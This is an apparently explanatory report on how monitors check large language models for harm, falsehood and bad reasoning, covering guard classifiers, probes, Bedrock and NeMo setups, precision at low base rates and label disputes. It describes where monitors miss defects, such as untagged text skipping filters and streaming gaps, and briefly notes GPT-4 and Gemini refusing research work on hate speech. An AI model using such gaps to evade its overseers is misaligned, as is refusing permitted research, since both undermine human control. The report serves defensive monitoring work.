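# Separate Ethics, Factuality and Reasoning Monitors for Large Language Models: Designs and Evidence

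## What the monitors are and how their accuracy is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give answers that are harmful, false or badly reasoned. Companies that deploy an LLM often use other models or programs, called monitors, to check the inputs and outputs of the LLM, called the base model. A monitor scores each input or output for a particular defect and flags those that seem defective. The company decides how to handle flagged items, for example by blocking the answer or having a person review it.

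Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 20 kilograms. The base model could get the recommended dose per kilogram wrong, which makes the answer false. It could quote the right dose per kilogram but multiply it wrongly, which is bad reasoning. Or it could answer correctly when the person asking has just written that they want to make the child ill, which makes the answer harmful even though it is true.

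These failures call for different evidence. An ethics monitor needs both the request and the answer, which it checks against a harm policy or a moral standard. A factuality monitor needs a reference to compare the answer with, such as a dosing table. A reasoning monitor can often find the error in the working itself. Some reasoning monitors search the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, for unwanted behaviour such as a plan to cheat on a task. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) points out that a safe prompt can still get an untruthful answer, which lists of safety categories tend to miss.

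Engineers sometimes call such checks "layers" of protection, meaning stages of checking around the model rather than layers of its neural network. One kind of monitor, the probe, also reads the network's layers.

### Kinds of monitor

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model, usually a small one, trained further on labelled examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how one was built. The Qwen team at Alibaba wrote a policy with nine categories of harm, ranging from violence to copyright violation. It then gathered more than 1.19 million examples, had larger Qwen models vote on labels for those that lacked them, and fine-tuned models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters on this data. The classifier reads an exchange and returns "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", along with a category. Classifiers like this, often called guards, take fairly little compute to run, but they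 apply the policy behind their training labels wherever they are used.

A general judge is an LLM not trained for the particular check. The operator writes the criterion into a prompt, appends the text and reads the verdict from the reply, so changing the criterion only means editing the prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used Gemini models this way at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tried eight other prompts and saw no significant improvement over their original one. Using a judge about as capable as the base model to check every interaction could double the cost of the service.

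Probes are much cheaper. While a language model runs, each layer of its network turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, the activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers instead of the text. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe multiplies the activations $x_j$ of each token by a learned list of weights $w$, averages over the $n$ tokens, adds a constant $b$, and squashes the result into a score between 0 and 1:

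$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b\right)$$

The probe adds almost no cost because the base model has already computed the activations. The team's best probes performed about as well as prompted Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But a probe needs access to the base model's activations, which customers who use a model over the internet usually don't have.

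A checker with tools gets its evidence from outside any model. To check factuality, it typically splits an answer into separate claims, searches for each one and compares the results with the claim. Searching is slower than running a classifier, and web pages can be wrong. To check reasoning, it may run code, redo a calculation, or pass a formalised argument to a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Proof checkers are among the most reliable kinds of software, but a person or model must first translate the argument into formal language, and a bad translation can lead the program to certify the wrong statement.

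### Review by a single model

The alternative to separate monitors is single-model review, in which one model checks everything. The easiest form to set up is self-review, in which the base model assesses its own exchange. Self-review needs no second model, but any knowledge gap that caused an error is still present when the model checks for that error. In whole-rubric judging, an operator instead gives one general judge the full list of criteria in a single call.

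One trained classifier can also cover several criteria. IBM's Granite Guardian has built-in criteria for harm, groundedness (whether an answer sticks to the documents supplied with it) and faulty function calls (the commands a model uses to operate software). Users can add their own criteria. In IBM's groundedness example, an answer dates the first showing of Andy Warhol's film *Eat* to December 24, 1922, but the supplied document gives July 16, 1964. The classifier returns "yes", meaning the risk is present. The newer version 4.1, a direct replacement, adds more risk definitions.

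IBM's examples name one criterion per call, though, so checking both harm and groundedness would take two calls to the same model. Used this way, Granite Guardian falls between a single reviewer and a set of separate monitors, which complicates any comparison between the two. If three monitors beat one reviewer, the gain might come from using different models, or merely from asking about one criterion at a time (per-criterion judging).

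*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* argues that the checks should be kept together because real queries often mix several risks, such as privacy and misuse, and forcing these into separate labels hides what matters for handling the request. It proposes a single guardian model that explains the risks in context.

### Thresholds, recall and false alarms

Most monitors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the monitor flags an item. Recall is the share of defective items that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both, so recall is of little use without the false-positive rate. For example, a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

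One way to avoid this problem is to compare recall at the same false-alarm rate. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set the thresholds of a probe and a text-reading LLM so that each flagged at most 5% of benign sessions in a validation set, which is data reserved for such tuning. On test data, the probe then caught 93.1% of harmful segments and the LLM caught 72.7%. Such comparisons do not always favour probes. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) treats the base model's own refusals as a detector of harmful requests, and found that internal monitors did no better than those refusals.

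*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign ones that merely sounded harmful. A single threshold may also not suit every category of harm within one monitor. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) calibrates a separate threshold for each label, so that high-risk categories can have high recall while categories with many legitimate questions get stricter control of false alarms.

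The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defective item scores above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, comparable to medium-sized LLM monitors. Because the AUROC always compares one defective item with one sound item, it is the same whether half of all traffic is defective or one item in a million. This makes it useful for comparing monitors, but an operator can't use it to predict how many flags will be right.

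### What happens when defects are rare

The number that does tell the operator this is precision, the share of flagged items that are truly defective. It depends heavily on how common defects are. Take 1,000,000 answers of which 1 in 1,000 is defective, and a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective answers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
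| Sound answers | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All answers | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor catches 900 of the 1,000 defective answers and wrongly flags 9,990 sound ones. Its precision is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%, so roughly eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms. On a benchmark where half the items are defective, the same monitor at the same threshold would have a precision of about 99%. For even half of its flags to be right in the example, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. (Adding more monitors usually adds more false alarms, by an amount that depends on how far their errors overlap.)

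Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula. With $\pi$ for the share of items that are defective,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{false-positive rate}}$$

One detector of hijacked AI agents had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions are attacked, its precision is only 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the proportion of harmless sessions that resemble attacks moved precision between 0.039 and 0.117.

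A detector's precision can be low even when defects are not very rare. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can foresee unethical actions, gives an example in which 8 of 100 queries are malicious. A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 9 others, for a precision of 44%.

How much precision an operator needs depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If a flag only triggers a second automatic check, 8% precision may be fine. If it goes to a person, reviewers may start to ignore even true alarms, a risk that *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes as alarm fatigue. Flags can also mislead the base model. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) inserted false warnings into sound derivations by Llama-3.1-8B, a small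 open model, and disrupted 13.0% or 22.8% of the derivations, depending on the kind of warning. For that model, flags would do more good than harm only if the monitor's precision were above a threshold of 56% to 59%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the least useful figure here. The monitor in the table is 99.0% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would catch nothing and still be 99.9% accurate.

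Even on a balanced test, accuracy does not show whether a monitor tends to flag benign content or miss harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) ran general judges and trained guards on the same items from seven safety benchmarks, with about half of the items harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, for an accuracy of 54%. OLMo-2-7B, another small model, flagged only 10% of the benign items but missed 54% of the harmful ones, for an accuracy of 68%. The first would overwhelm a service with false alarms, while the second would let most of the harmful content through.

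### Who decided what counts as defective

All of these measures require knowing which items are truly defective. In practice, evaluators measure a monitor's recall against the labels in a test set.

Any two competent people, or a calculator, will give the same label to an arithmetic answer. Labels for many factual claims are nearly as reliable when there is an agreed source. For instance, anyone can check whether the document in IBM's example gives 1922 for the film. Labels are less reliable when sources conflict, or when the labeler must judge whether an argument in ordinary prose is good enough.

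Ethics labels are the most subjective. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows this with a classifier that can run in a strict mode, which counts "controversial" items as unsafe, or a loose mode, which counts them as safe. On the Aegis benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model has an F1 score (a single figure that combines precision and recall) of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, loose mode scores higher, at 81.3 compared with 68.8 in strict mode. The model is the same in both modes, and the scores differ because of how closely its line between safe and unsafe matches the labellers' line. *CourtGuard* (2026) audited samples from several safety benchmarks against one common policy and found that some of the labels flipped.

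A large share of a guard's apparent mistakes can therefore be disputes about labels. Astroware AI, which makes HaloGuard, had 1,420 of the guard's errors reviewed against the company's own policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that 77% of the reviewed misses were mislabelled benchmark items, such as "Tell me a joke about men", which was marked harmful. Correcting the labels cut the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some of that improvement is surely real, but the company was judging its own guard by its own policy. The review also covered only items where the guard and the benchmark disagreed, not items both got wrong, so the corrections could hardly fail to improve the score.

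Both human and LLM annotators often disagree about these labels. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of LLM annotators gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of samples from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. *BabelSafe* (2026) takes its "ground truth" from a vote of five LLMs and keeps only items on which at least four agree. Those labels match human ones 81.6% of the time, and dropping the disputed items probably makes the test easier than classifying real traffic. Human annotators for *PreAct-Bench* reached an average agreement of 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest, at 0.36, in cybersecurity, even though the annotators had a background in the field. Expertise does not seem to ensure agreement in medicine either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) found that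 board-certified psychiatrists could not reliably agree on whether AI answers were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes this to differing clinical frameworks and norms rather than carelessness.

Labels can still be informative when annotators disagree about them. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled borderline prompts that a strong guard had got wrong, and their agreement was a moderate 0.55 on a similar scale. Training a classifier on the pooled new labels instead of the originals raised its average F1 on held-out tests slightly, from 0.800 to 0.811.

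## Ways to arrange monitors around a base model

An operator setting up separate monitors has to decide what each one reads, when it runs, what happens when it flags something, and how to combine the verdicts. These choices determine how much the monitors cost to run and how much delay they add, and some also limit which errors the monitors can catch.

Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a 20 kg child, and the base model answers from a leaflet that allows 15 mg per kilogram in a single dose and at most 60 mg per kilogram in 24 hours. (These figures are for illustration and are not dosing advice.) The limits for this child are therefore 300 mg per dose and 1,200 mg in 24 hours. But the model misquotes the daily maximum as 90 mg per kilogram and miscalculates 15 mg/kg × 20 kg as 400 mg.

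The table shows which monitor should catch each mistake. In the last row, a parent has written that they want to make the child ill.

| Defect | Ethics monitor | Factuality monitor | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily maximum misquoted as 90 mg/kg | Passes | Flags | Passes |
| 15 mg/kg × 20 kg written as 400 mg | Passes | May pass | Flags |
| Correct doses, but the parent wants to make the child ill | Flags | Passes | Passes |

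The factuality monitor may miss the 400 mg because the leaflet gives no figure for a 20 kg child.

### Three checks in Amazon Bedrock

A commercial product that comes close to this division is Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, which checks the traffic to and from LLMs on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Of the six kinds of filter in AWS's *Create your guardrail*, three matter here. Content filters look for harmful material such as hate, violence and misconduct. Contextual grounding checks compare an answer with a source. Automated Reasoning checks test an answer against rules that the operator supplies. (The other filters block chosen topics, chosen words and personal data.)

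The grounding check takes the leaflet, the question and the answer. It scores separately whether the answer sticks to the source and whether it addresses the question, and the operator sets a minimum for each score. The 90 mg/kg should get a low grounding score, but the correct dose of 300 mg might too, because the leaflet never states it. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the default "Classic" tier lowers the score for anything the source does not state, even a reasonable inference. The "Standard" tier allows for answers that include reasoning, so it would suit this case better.

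To set up an Automated Reasoning check, the operator uploads a document such as a dosing policy, and AWS's software turns it into logical rules and a list of variables. Language models then translate each answer into values for those variables, such as weight = 20 kg and dose = 400 mg, and the software checks them against the rules using formal logic. Given a rule that a dose may not exceed 15 mg per kg of body weight, the software would prove the 400 mg dose wrong. It would also catch the misquotation if there were a rule about the daily maximum, so this check overlaps with a factuality monitor. It tests whether an answer obeys the operator's rules, not how the base model reached it.

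When AWS released the feature to all customers, its announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertised up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses. That figure doesn't show the recall or the false-positive rate, and "up to" makes it a best case. Like a proof checker, the system also depends on an accurate translation, as AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* acknowledges.

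### What each monitor reads

A monitor can read the prompt, the answer or both. It can also read the chain of thought or the base model's activations. Some defects can appear in only one of these places. IBM's Granite Guardian checks the prompt for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and the answer for ungrounded claims. Its harm check can run on either (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, *Granite Guardian*, 2024).

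When a parent wants to make the child ill, the answer looks harmless without the request, and an operator using Bedrock could accidentally hide the request from the content filters. To run the grounding check, the operator's software tags the leaflet as the source and the question as the query. The content filters don't check text that has only those tags, so they would check the answer, which gives a correct dose, but not the sentence about making the child ill. The operator can fix this by adding a second tag to the question.

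The chain of thought matters when the answer leaves out the working. If the parent sees only "give 400 mg", the faulty multiplication may appear only in the chain of thought, and a monitor that reads just the answer has to redo the calculation from the question and the leaflet. Bedrock's content filters skip the base model's reasoning, so an operator who wants to search that reasoning for unwanted behaviour needs another tool.

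### When the checks run

NeMo Guardrails, a software library from the chipmaker NVIDIA, lets operators attach checks, called rails, at five points. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, input rails check the prompt before the base model runs, retrieval rails filter the documents the system has looked up, dialog rails steer the conversation, execution rails check calls to outside software, and output rails check the answer. Operators can use NVIDIA's own safety models, other open models, prompts to a general judge model or paid services for these checks, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog*. *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI* (Etikala, 2026) gives an example in which the rails run in a separate program between the user and an existing AI agent, without changes to the agent's code.

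The position of a check limits what it can find. An input rail could stop the malicious parent but not the two dosing mistakes, which don't exist until the base model has written its answer. A retrieval rail could discard an outdated leaflet, but a later factuality monitor would probably miss the problem because it would compare the answer with the same leaflet.

Early checks are also cheaper when they flag something. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that if a guardrail blocks the prompt, the customer pays for that check but not for the base model. If it blocks the answer, the customer pays for both checks and the blocked answer.

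Checking during generation is harder. Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing each word as the model produces it. By default, NeMo holds back the whole answer until the output rails finish, but its streaming mode checks the answer in chunks. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* suggests chunks of 200 to 256 tokens when the monitor needs context, such as to find false claims, and 128 when speed matters more. Each check includes some of the preceding text, 50 tokens by default, so that a violation split between two chunks is easier to catch. The monitor can still miss an error if the base model states a dose per kilogram in one paragraph and multiplies it several paragraphs later.

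One NeMo setting sends each token to the user immediately and checks each chunk once it is complete. This removes the wait, but the parent may already have read "400 mg" when the monitor flags it. Bedrock offers the same choice. By default it holds each chunk until the scan ends. In the faster mode, described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, it sends chunks immediately and blocks only the later ones. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a similar trade-off for the company's guardrails library, which waits for every check by default. Automated Reasoning checks don't offer this choice because they need the complete answer. A few seconds' wait seems well worth it for a medicine dose.

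Input checks can run while the base model generates its answer, without adding risk for the user. A copy of NVIDIA's changelog on Gitpedia describes "speculative generation", in which the base model starts answering while the input rails are still checking the prompt. The system releases the answer only if the prompt passes. This saves time on prompts that pass but wastes some computation on those that are blocked.

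### Parallel, series and cascade

Let $c_i$ be the compute needed to run monitor $i$ on an answer and $t_i$ the time it takes. In a cascade, where the monitor that uses less compute runs first, let $p$ be the share of answers it passes to the second monitor.

| Arrangement | Average cost per answer | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Three in parallel | $c_1 + c_2 + c_3$ | The longest of $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ |
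| Three in series | $c_1 + c_2 + c_3$ | $t_1 + t_2 + t_3$ |
| Cascade of two | $c_1 + p \times c_2$ | $t_1$ for most answers, $t_1 + t_2$ for the share $p$ |

A series of monitors can stop at the first flag, which saves the compute the remaining monitors would use. But when only 1% of answers are flagged, this saves less than 1% of the total.

Bedrock's prices give a sense of scale. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* pricing page listed content filters at $0.15, grounding checks at $0.10 and Automated Reasoning checks at $0.17 per policy, in each case for 1,000 "text units" of up to 1,000 characters. Suppose the leaflet has 4,000 characters, the question 200 and the answer 700. For 1,000 such exchanges:

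- Content filters read the question and the answer separately, which makes 2,000 units and costs $0.30.
- The grounding check reads all 4,900 characters of each exchange, which makes 5,000 units and costs $0.50.
- One Automated Reasoning policy reads the question and answer together, which makes 1,000 units and costs $0.17.

The total is $0.97, or about a tenth of a cent per exchange. The grounding check has the lowest unit price but accounts for half the bill because it processes the leaflet. Three monitors can cost less than three times as much as a single reviewer, since only the factuality monitor needs the long source. If an operator sends the leaflet to three general judges, each must process it, while whole-rubric judging processes it only once.

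Running in parallel suits monitors that don't depend on each other. NVIDIA recommends it when rails spend most of their time waiting for outside services, but advises against it when they compete for the same processor, because it may then save no time. *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* also warns that rails which alter the prompt can cause errors. For example, if one rail removes the child's name while another is reading the prompt, the second may work from the wrong version.

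Cascades save the most compute when the second monitor uses a lot of it. Suppose a small classifier uses 1 unit of compute and takes 50 milliseconds, a general judge uses 20 units and takes 2 seconds, and the classifier sends 5% of answers to the judge. The average is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per answer, a tenth of what running the judge on every answer would take. Most users wait 50 milliseconds, and one in twenty waits 2.05 seconds. Probes like those of Kramár and colleagues use so little compute that $c_1$ is close to zero, and nearly all of the average comes from $p \times c_2$.

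A cascade can't have higher recall than its first monitor, because the judge never receives the answers that the classifier passes. If the classifier catches 90% of defective answers and the judge confirms 90% of those, the cascade catches 81%.

Both monitors in a cascade must also detect the same defect. A harm score gives almost no information about an arithmetic error such as 15 × 20 = 400, so an operator can't use a low-compute ethics monitor to decide which answers need their arithmetic checked. Three criteria need three cascades, or a first stage that selects answers by topic, for example by sending every answer that mentions a dose to the monitors that use more compute.

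### What happens after a flag

When a monitor flags an answer, the system can block it, remove part of it, have the base model rewrite it, add a warning, pass it to a stronger model or a person, or just log it. Bedrock's content filters can block, and its grounding check can either block or only report. Automated Reasoning checks only return a finding and leave any further action to the operator's own software.

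AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends a response for each type of finding. The software should serve a "valid" answer and ask the user to clarify a question with contradictory or ambiguous facts. The 400 mg dose would be "invalid", and the finding would include the rule it breaks. The software would then send the base model its answer and the finding, ask for a corrected version, and check that too. AWS suggests limiting this to two to five rounds, after which the software returns the best attempt with a warning or falls back to a standard message. For a wrong medicine dose, the standard message is surely better.

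Rewriting is slow because each round has to wait for the one before. If an answer takes time $g$ to generate and $c$ to check, a limit of $k$ rewrites means a worst-case time of about $(k+1)(g+c)$. Five rewrites would take six generations and six checks. Every monitor should check the new version, not just the monitor that raised the flag, because the base model could drop the sentence about the daily maximum or add a new false claim while correcting the multiplication.

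Sending flagged answers to human reviewers costs far more per item, and the delay depends on staffing. At the 8% precision of the earlier example, reviewers would spend most of their time on sound answers.

Operators also need a plan for when a monitor returns no verdict. A connector from MuleSoft, which makes software for linking other systems, waits five seconds for Bedrock by default and then rejects the request, though an operator can set it to let traffic through unchecked. NVIDIA's NeMo also blocks an answer, giving it a score of 0, if the fact-checking model runs out of tokens before reaching a verdict. In two of Bedrock's interfaces, Automated Reasoning checks do not run if the operator forgets to tag the text. The request still succeeds without an error message, and the only sign of the missed check is a usage counter that reads zero.

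### Combining the verdicts

The simplest rule is to block an answer if any monitor flags it. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a version of NeMo that works this way, in which each rail reports its own status and a text has to pass them all. Similarly, AWS suggests acting on the most severe finding when one answer produces several Automated Reasoning findings. The rule suits monitors that look for different defects, since one serious defect is enough to make an answer unfit to send, but it also causes more false alarms.

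Majority voting works badly when each monitor checks a different criterion. Suppose the base model quotes the daily maximum correctly and gets only the multiplication wrong. The reasoning monitor flags the answer, but the ethics and factuality monitors pass it, so the parent receives a dose that is a third too high. Majority voting makes more sense when several monitors check for the same defect, for example when three general judges each redo the multiplication.

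Averaging the monitors' scores can also hide a serious defect. If the ethics, factuality and reasoning monitors give an answer defect scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.95, the average is 0.37, which is below a threshold of 0.5. Giving the reasoning monitor more weight would help here, but a low score for harm would still partly offset a high score for bad arithmetic.

An operator can also let one or more monitors block a response, while the others trigger a milder action, such as a warning or a log entry. A pharmacy might let the factuality and reasoning monitors block responses, while a service for writing crime novels might let only the ethics monitor do so.

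Bedrock's relevance check splits a long answer into chunks and accepts the whole answer if any chunk addresses the question. This rule is reasonable for relevance because the user does get an answer somewhere in the text. A monitor that checked doses the same way would accept an answer containing the incorrect 400 mg dose as long as another chunk was correct.

Monitors can reach different verdicts on the same answer and all be right. When the malicious parent gets the correct dose, the factuality monitor passes the answer because it is true, and the ethics monitor flags it because it is dangerous. The pass is no evidence against the flag, so the two should not cancel out. The decision is harder when a nurse asks how much paracetamol would poison a 20 kg child. An accurate answer could help someone treat an overdose or cause one, so the factuality monitor can't determine whether to give it.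 The operator can find out more about who is asking, choose something milder than blocking, such as adding the number of a poisons helpline, or leave the decision to a person.

### Settling disagreements by debate

*A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (Chang, 2025) proposes two ethics monitors in an arrangement modeled on the branches of government. The base model is the executive. DIKE acts as the legislature and sets ethical limits, while ERIS acts as the judiciary and challenges DIKE's decisions in light of local culture. Neither is a factuality or reasoning monitor.

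DIKE places a text on a scale of emotional tone, for instance seven steps from despair to joy, and proposes changes if the text falls outside the operator's allowed range. DIKE and ERIS then argue over the proposal. Their prompts include a "contentiousness" level, which sets how combative both sides should be and starts at 90%. The program divides this number by 1.2 before each round and stops when it falls below 10%. This gives 12 rounds with two model calls each, or 24 calls in series, not counting the opening and closing remarks. If the two sides reach an impasse, a person decides.

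In an example from the ICML 2025 poster for Chang's *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment*, DIKE flags a statement that men normally greet friends with a kiss on both cheeks. ERIS points out that the user is in France, where this is a standard greeting, and the system approves the text with a note on the custom. Chang also reports that 5% of cases were escalated to people. That figure does not show whether the other 95% of decisions were right.

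The tests of the framework are small and only loosely related to its purpose. Chang had planned to use hate speech, but GPT-4 and Gemini refused to process it, so the experiments used love letters. GPT-4 rewrote 54 letters in different emotional tones to produce training data, and 24 other letters formed the test set. DIKE classified their tone 11.3 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4 with a plain prompt, a difference of roughly three letters. The correct labels were the averaged judgements of GPT-4, Gemini and five students, so GPT-4 was both a labeller and the baseline. The paper reports no measured result for the debate between DIKE and ERIS, the most distinctive part of the design.

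An example in the paper also shows why an ethics monitor can't replace a factuality monitor. DIKE takes a hostile sentence about immigrants "flooding" into a country and rewrites it in calm language, but keeps the claim that more than 500,000 people entered illegally in the last year. Nothing in the procedure checks that number, so an answer that calmly recommends 400 mg of paracetamol would presumably pass too.

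### When no monitor is responsible

Now suppose the base model corrects both mistakes. It tells the parent to give 300 mg per dose and no more than 1,200 mg a day, and its working is right. But many cold and flu remedies also contain paracetamol, and the answer does not tell the parent to count them towards the daily maximum. A child who takes both could overdose.

The factuality monitor finds only true claims in the answer, the reasoning monitor finds only valid steps, and the ethics monitor finds an ordinary question and a helpful reply. All three work correctly and none raises a flag, so no rule for combining their verdicts can help.

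Automated Reasoning checks could catch this omission, but only if somebody had given the policy a variable for other medicines that contain paracetamol. The checks could then return "satisfiable", the finding for an answer that is correct under some conditions but leaves out others, and report that the answer is safe only when the child isn't taking any of those medicines. Without that variable, the result could be "valid". AWS gives the example of a student who says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The check may return "valid" if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine.

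An operator could add a fourth monitor for completeness, with a checklist of warnings for each medicine. This would help when the missing warning is on the list. Alternatively, the operator could ask a general judge a broad question, such as whether a pharmacist would be happy to send the answer. The judge might catch the missing warning because it isn't limited to checking for harm, truth or logic. This is one of the better arguments for keeping some single-model review alongside separate monitors, although a broad question also makes it easier for the judge to miss a specific error such as the 400 mg.

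### One model for harm and grounding

Granite Guardian partly combines the two approaches. Padhi and colleagues trained versions with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters on a mixture of human labels and synthetic examples, so that one model could do work usually split between harm classifiers and hallucination detectors. The model returns a verdict and a confidence score. It reached an AUROC of 0.871 on benchmarks of harmful content and 0.854 on benchmarks of answers drawn from retrieved documents. The difference between these scores is weak evidence of which task the model does better, since the benchmarks differ in difficulty.

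For the dosing answer, the groundedness call would need the leaflet and should flag the 90 mg/kg figure. The original model has no built-in criterion for faulty arithmetic, so catching the 400 mg error would require another tool or a criterion written by the operator. The operator could also write a criterion for missing warnings, but the published scores don't cover either of these custom criteria.

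Hosting one model takes less memory than hosting two of the same size, but with one call per criterion, the amount of computation grows with the number of criteria much as it does with separate monitors. Every verdict also depends on the same model, so a weakness in how it handles medical language, for example, could affect both the harm and groundedness checks. Using different models does not guarantee better checks, however. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* notes that how well NeMo's fact-checking prompt performs depends strongly on how well the chosen model follows it, and suggests using a model built for the task if a general one proves unreliable.

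## Benchmark tests of ethics monitors

An ethics monitor can be either a harm-policy classifier or a moral judge. A harm-policy classifier checks an exchange against a written list of forbidden content, such as instructions for making weapons. A moral judge assesses whether conduct is right, which such lists often don't settle. For example, most harm policies allow advice on whether to put an elderly parent in a care home against their wishes, but some of that advice would still be callous.

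There is far more evidence about harm-policy classifiers than about monitors that make moral judgements. Several companies publish harm-policy classifiers, and researchers have tested them on well over a dozen public datasets. There are fewer tests of moral judgement, and most measure how well a model reasons through a dilemma itself. A monitor would need a different skill, which is noticing moral faults in another model's answer.

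### How a harm-policy classifier produces a score

Many later guards resemble Meta's first one, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 that Meta fine-tuned on a fairly small set of labelled exchanges and described in *Llama Guard* (2023). A guard of this type works in four steps:

1. The operator's software puts the list of harm categories and the exchange into one prompt, with an instruction to assess either the user's message or the base model's answer.
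2. The guard computes a probability for every token that could come next.
3. The software reads the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe" and turns them into a score.
4. If the guard writes "unsafe", it then names the category.

The score is the share of the probability that goes to "unsafe":

$$\text{score} = \frac{p(\text{unsafe})}{p(\text{safe}) + p(\text{unsafe})}$$

If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.24 and "safe" has 0.72, the score is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.72) = 0.25. This exchange would pass at a threshold of 0.5 but be flagged at 0.2.

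Software that receives only the verdict, without its probability, can't set a threshold this way. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a rival product, criticizes Qwen3Guard for returning its verdict as text, but Alibaba publishes the model, so anyone who runs it can read the probabilities. The paper's better criticism is that Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes apply to all categories at once, so an operator can't be strict about self-harm and loose about copyright.

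### Guards with fixed categories

Qwen3Guard's line between safe and unsafe depends on its mix of training examples as well as its written policy. When the Qwen team doubled the share of safe examples without changing the policy, the guard passed borderline items it had previously flagged. The team used this effect to create the "controversial" label. It trained a strict and a loose model on one half of the data, ran both on the other half, and marked an item as controversial if their labels differed.

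The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares Qwen3Guard with seven other guard models. On seven English datasets of prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version has an average F1 of 90.0, compared with 87.0 for the best rival, PolyGuard. That average uses the better of Qwen3Guard's two modes, strict and loose, for each dataset, but an operator has to choose a mode before seeing any labels. With one mode throughout, the average is 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below PolyGuard's. On seven datasets of answers, Qwen3Guard leads in either mode, with 83.6 or 82.4 compared with 79.9 for the best rival, WildGuard.

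The choice of mode matters more for prompts because their labels vary more across datasets. The Qwen team suggests that some dataset makers label a borderline prompt safe because the base model may well answer it safely, while others label it harmful in case the model doesn't.

### Guards that read the operator's policy

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that changing a conventional classifier's policy usually means retraining it. Operators could already partly adjust Llama Guard's policy by editing the categories in its prompt. Newer guards take the whole policy as an input.

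OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) introduced two such models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. According to Mozilla's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, its software for running different guards uses the policy as the system message (the standing instructions a model receives before the text it assesses). The model then reasons about the text and ends with either "violation" or "safe".

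OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the safeguard models when the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, when there are too few examples to train one, or when label quality matters more than speed. The models outperformed the much larger gpt-5-thinking on OpenAI's internal test with several policies, according to TechInformed. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on many labelled examples can do better on some complex risks, and that the models' reasoning may take too much time and compute to run on all traffic.

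Other policy-reading guards are smaller. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a wide range of policies and tested on DynaBench, a set of conversations with rules the guards had not seen. The largest model had the highest average score among the guards compared, and it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini even without writing out its reasoning. PolicyGuard-4B has the narrower purpose of detecting when an AI agent breaks a policy.

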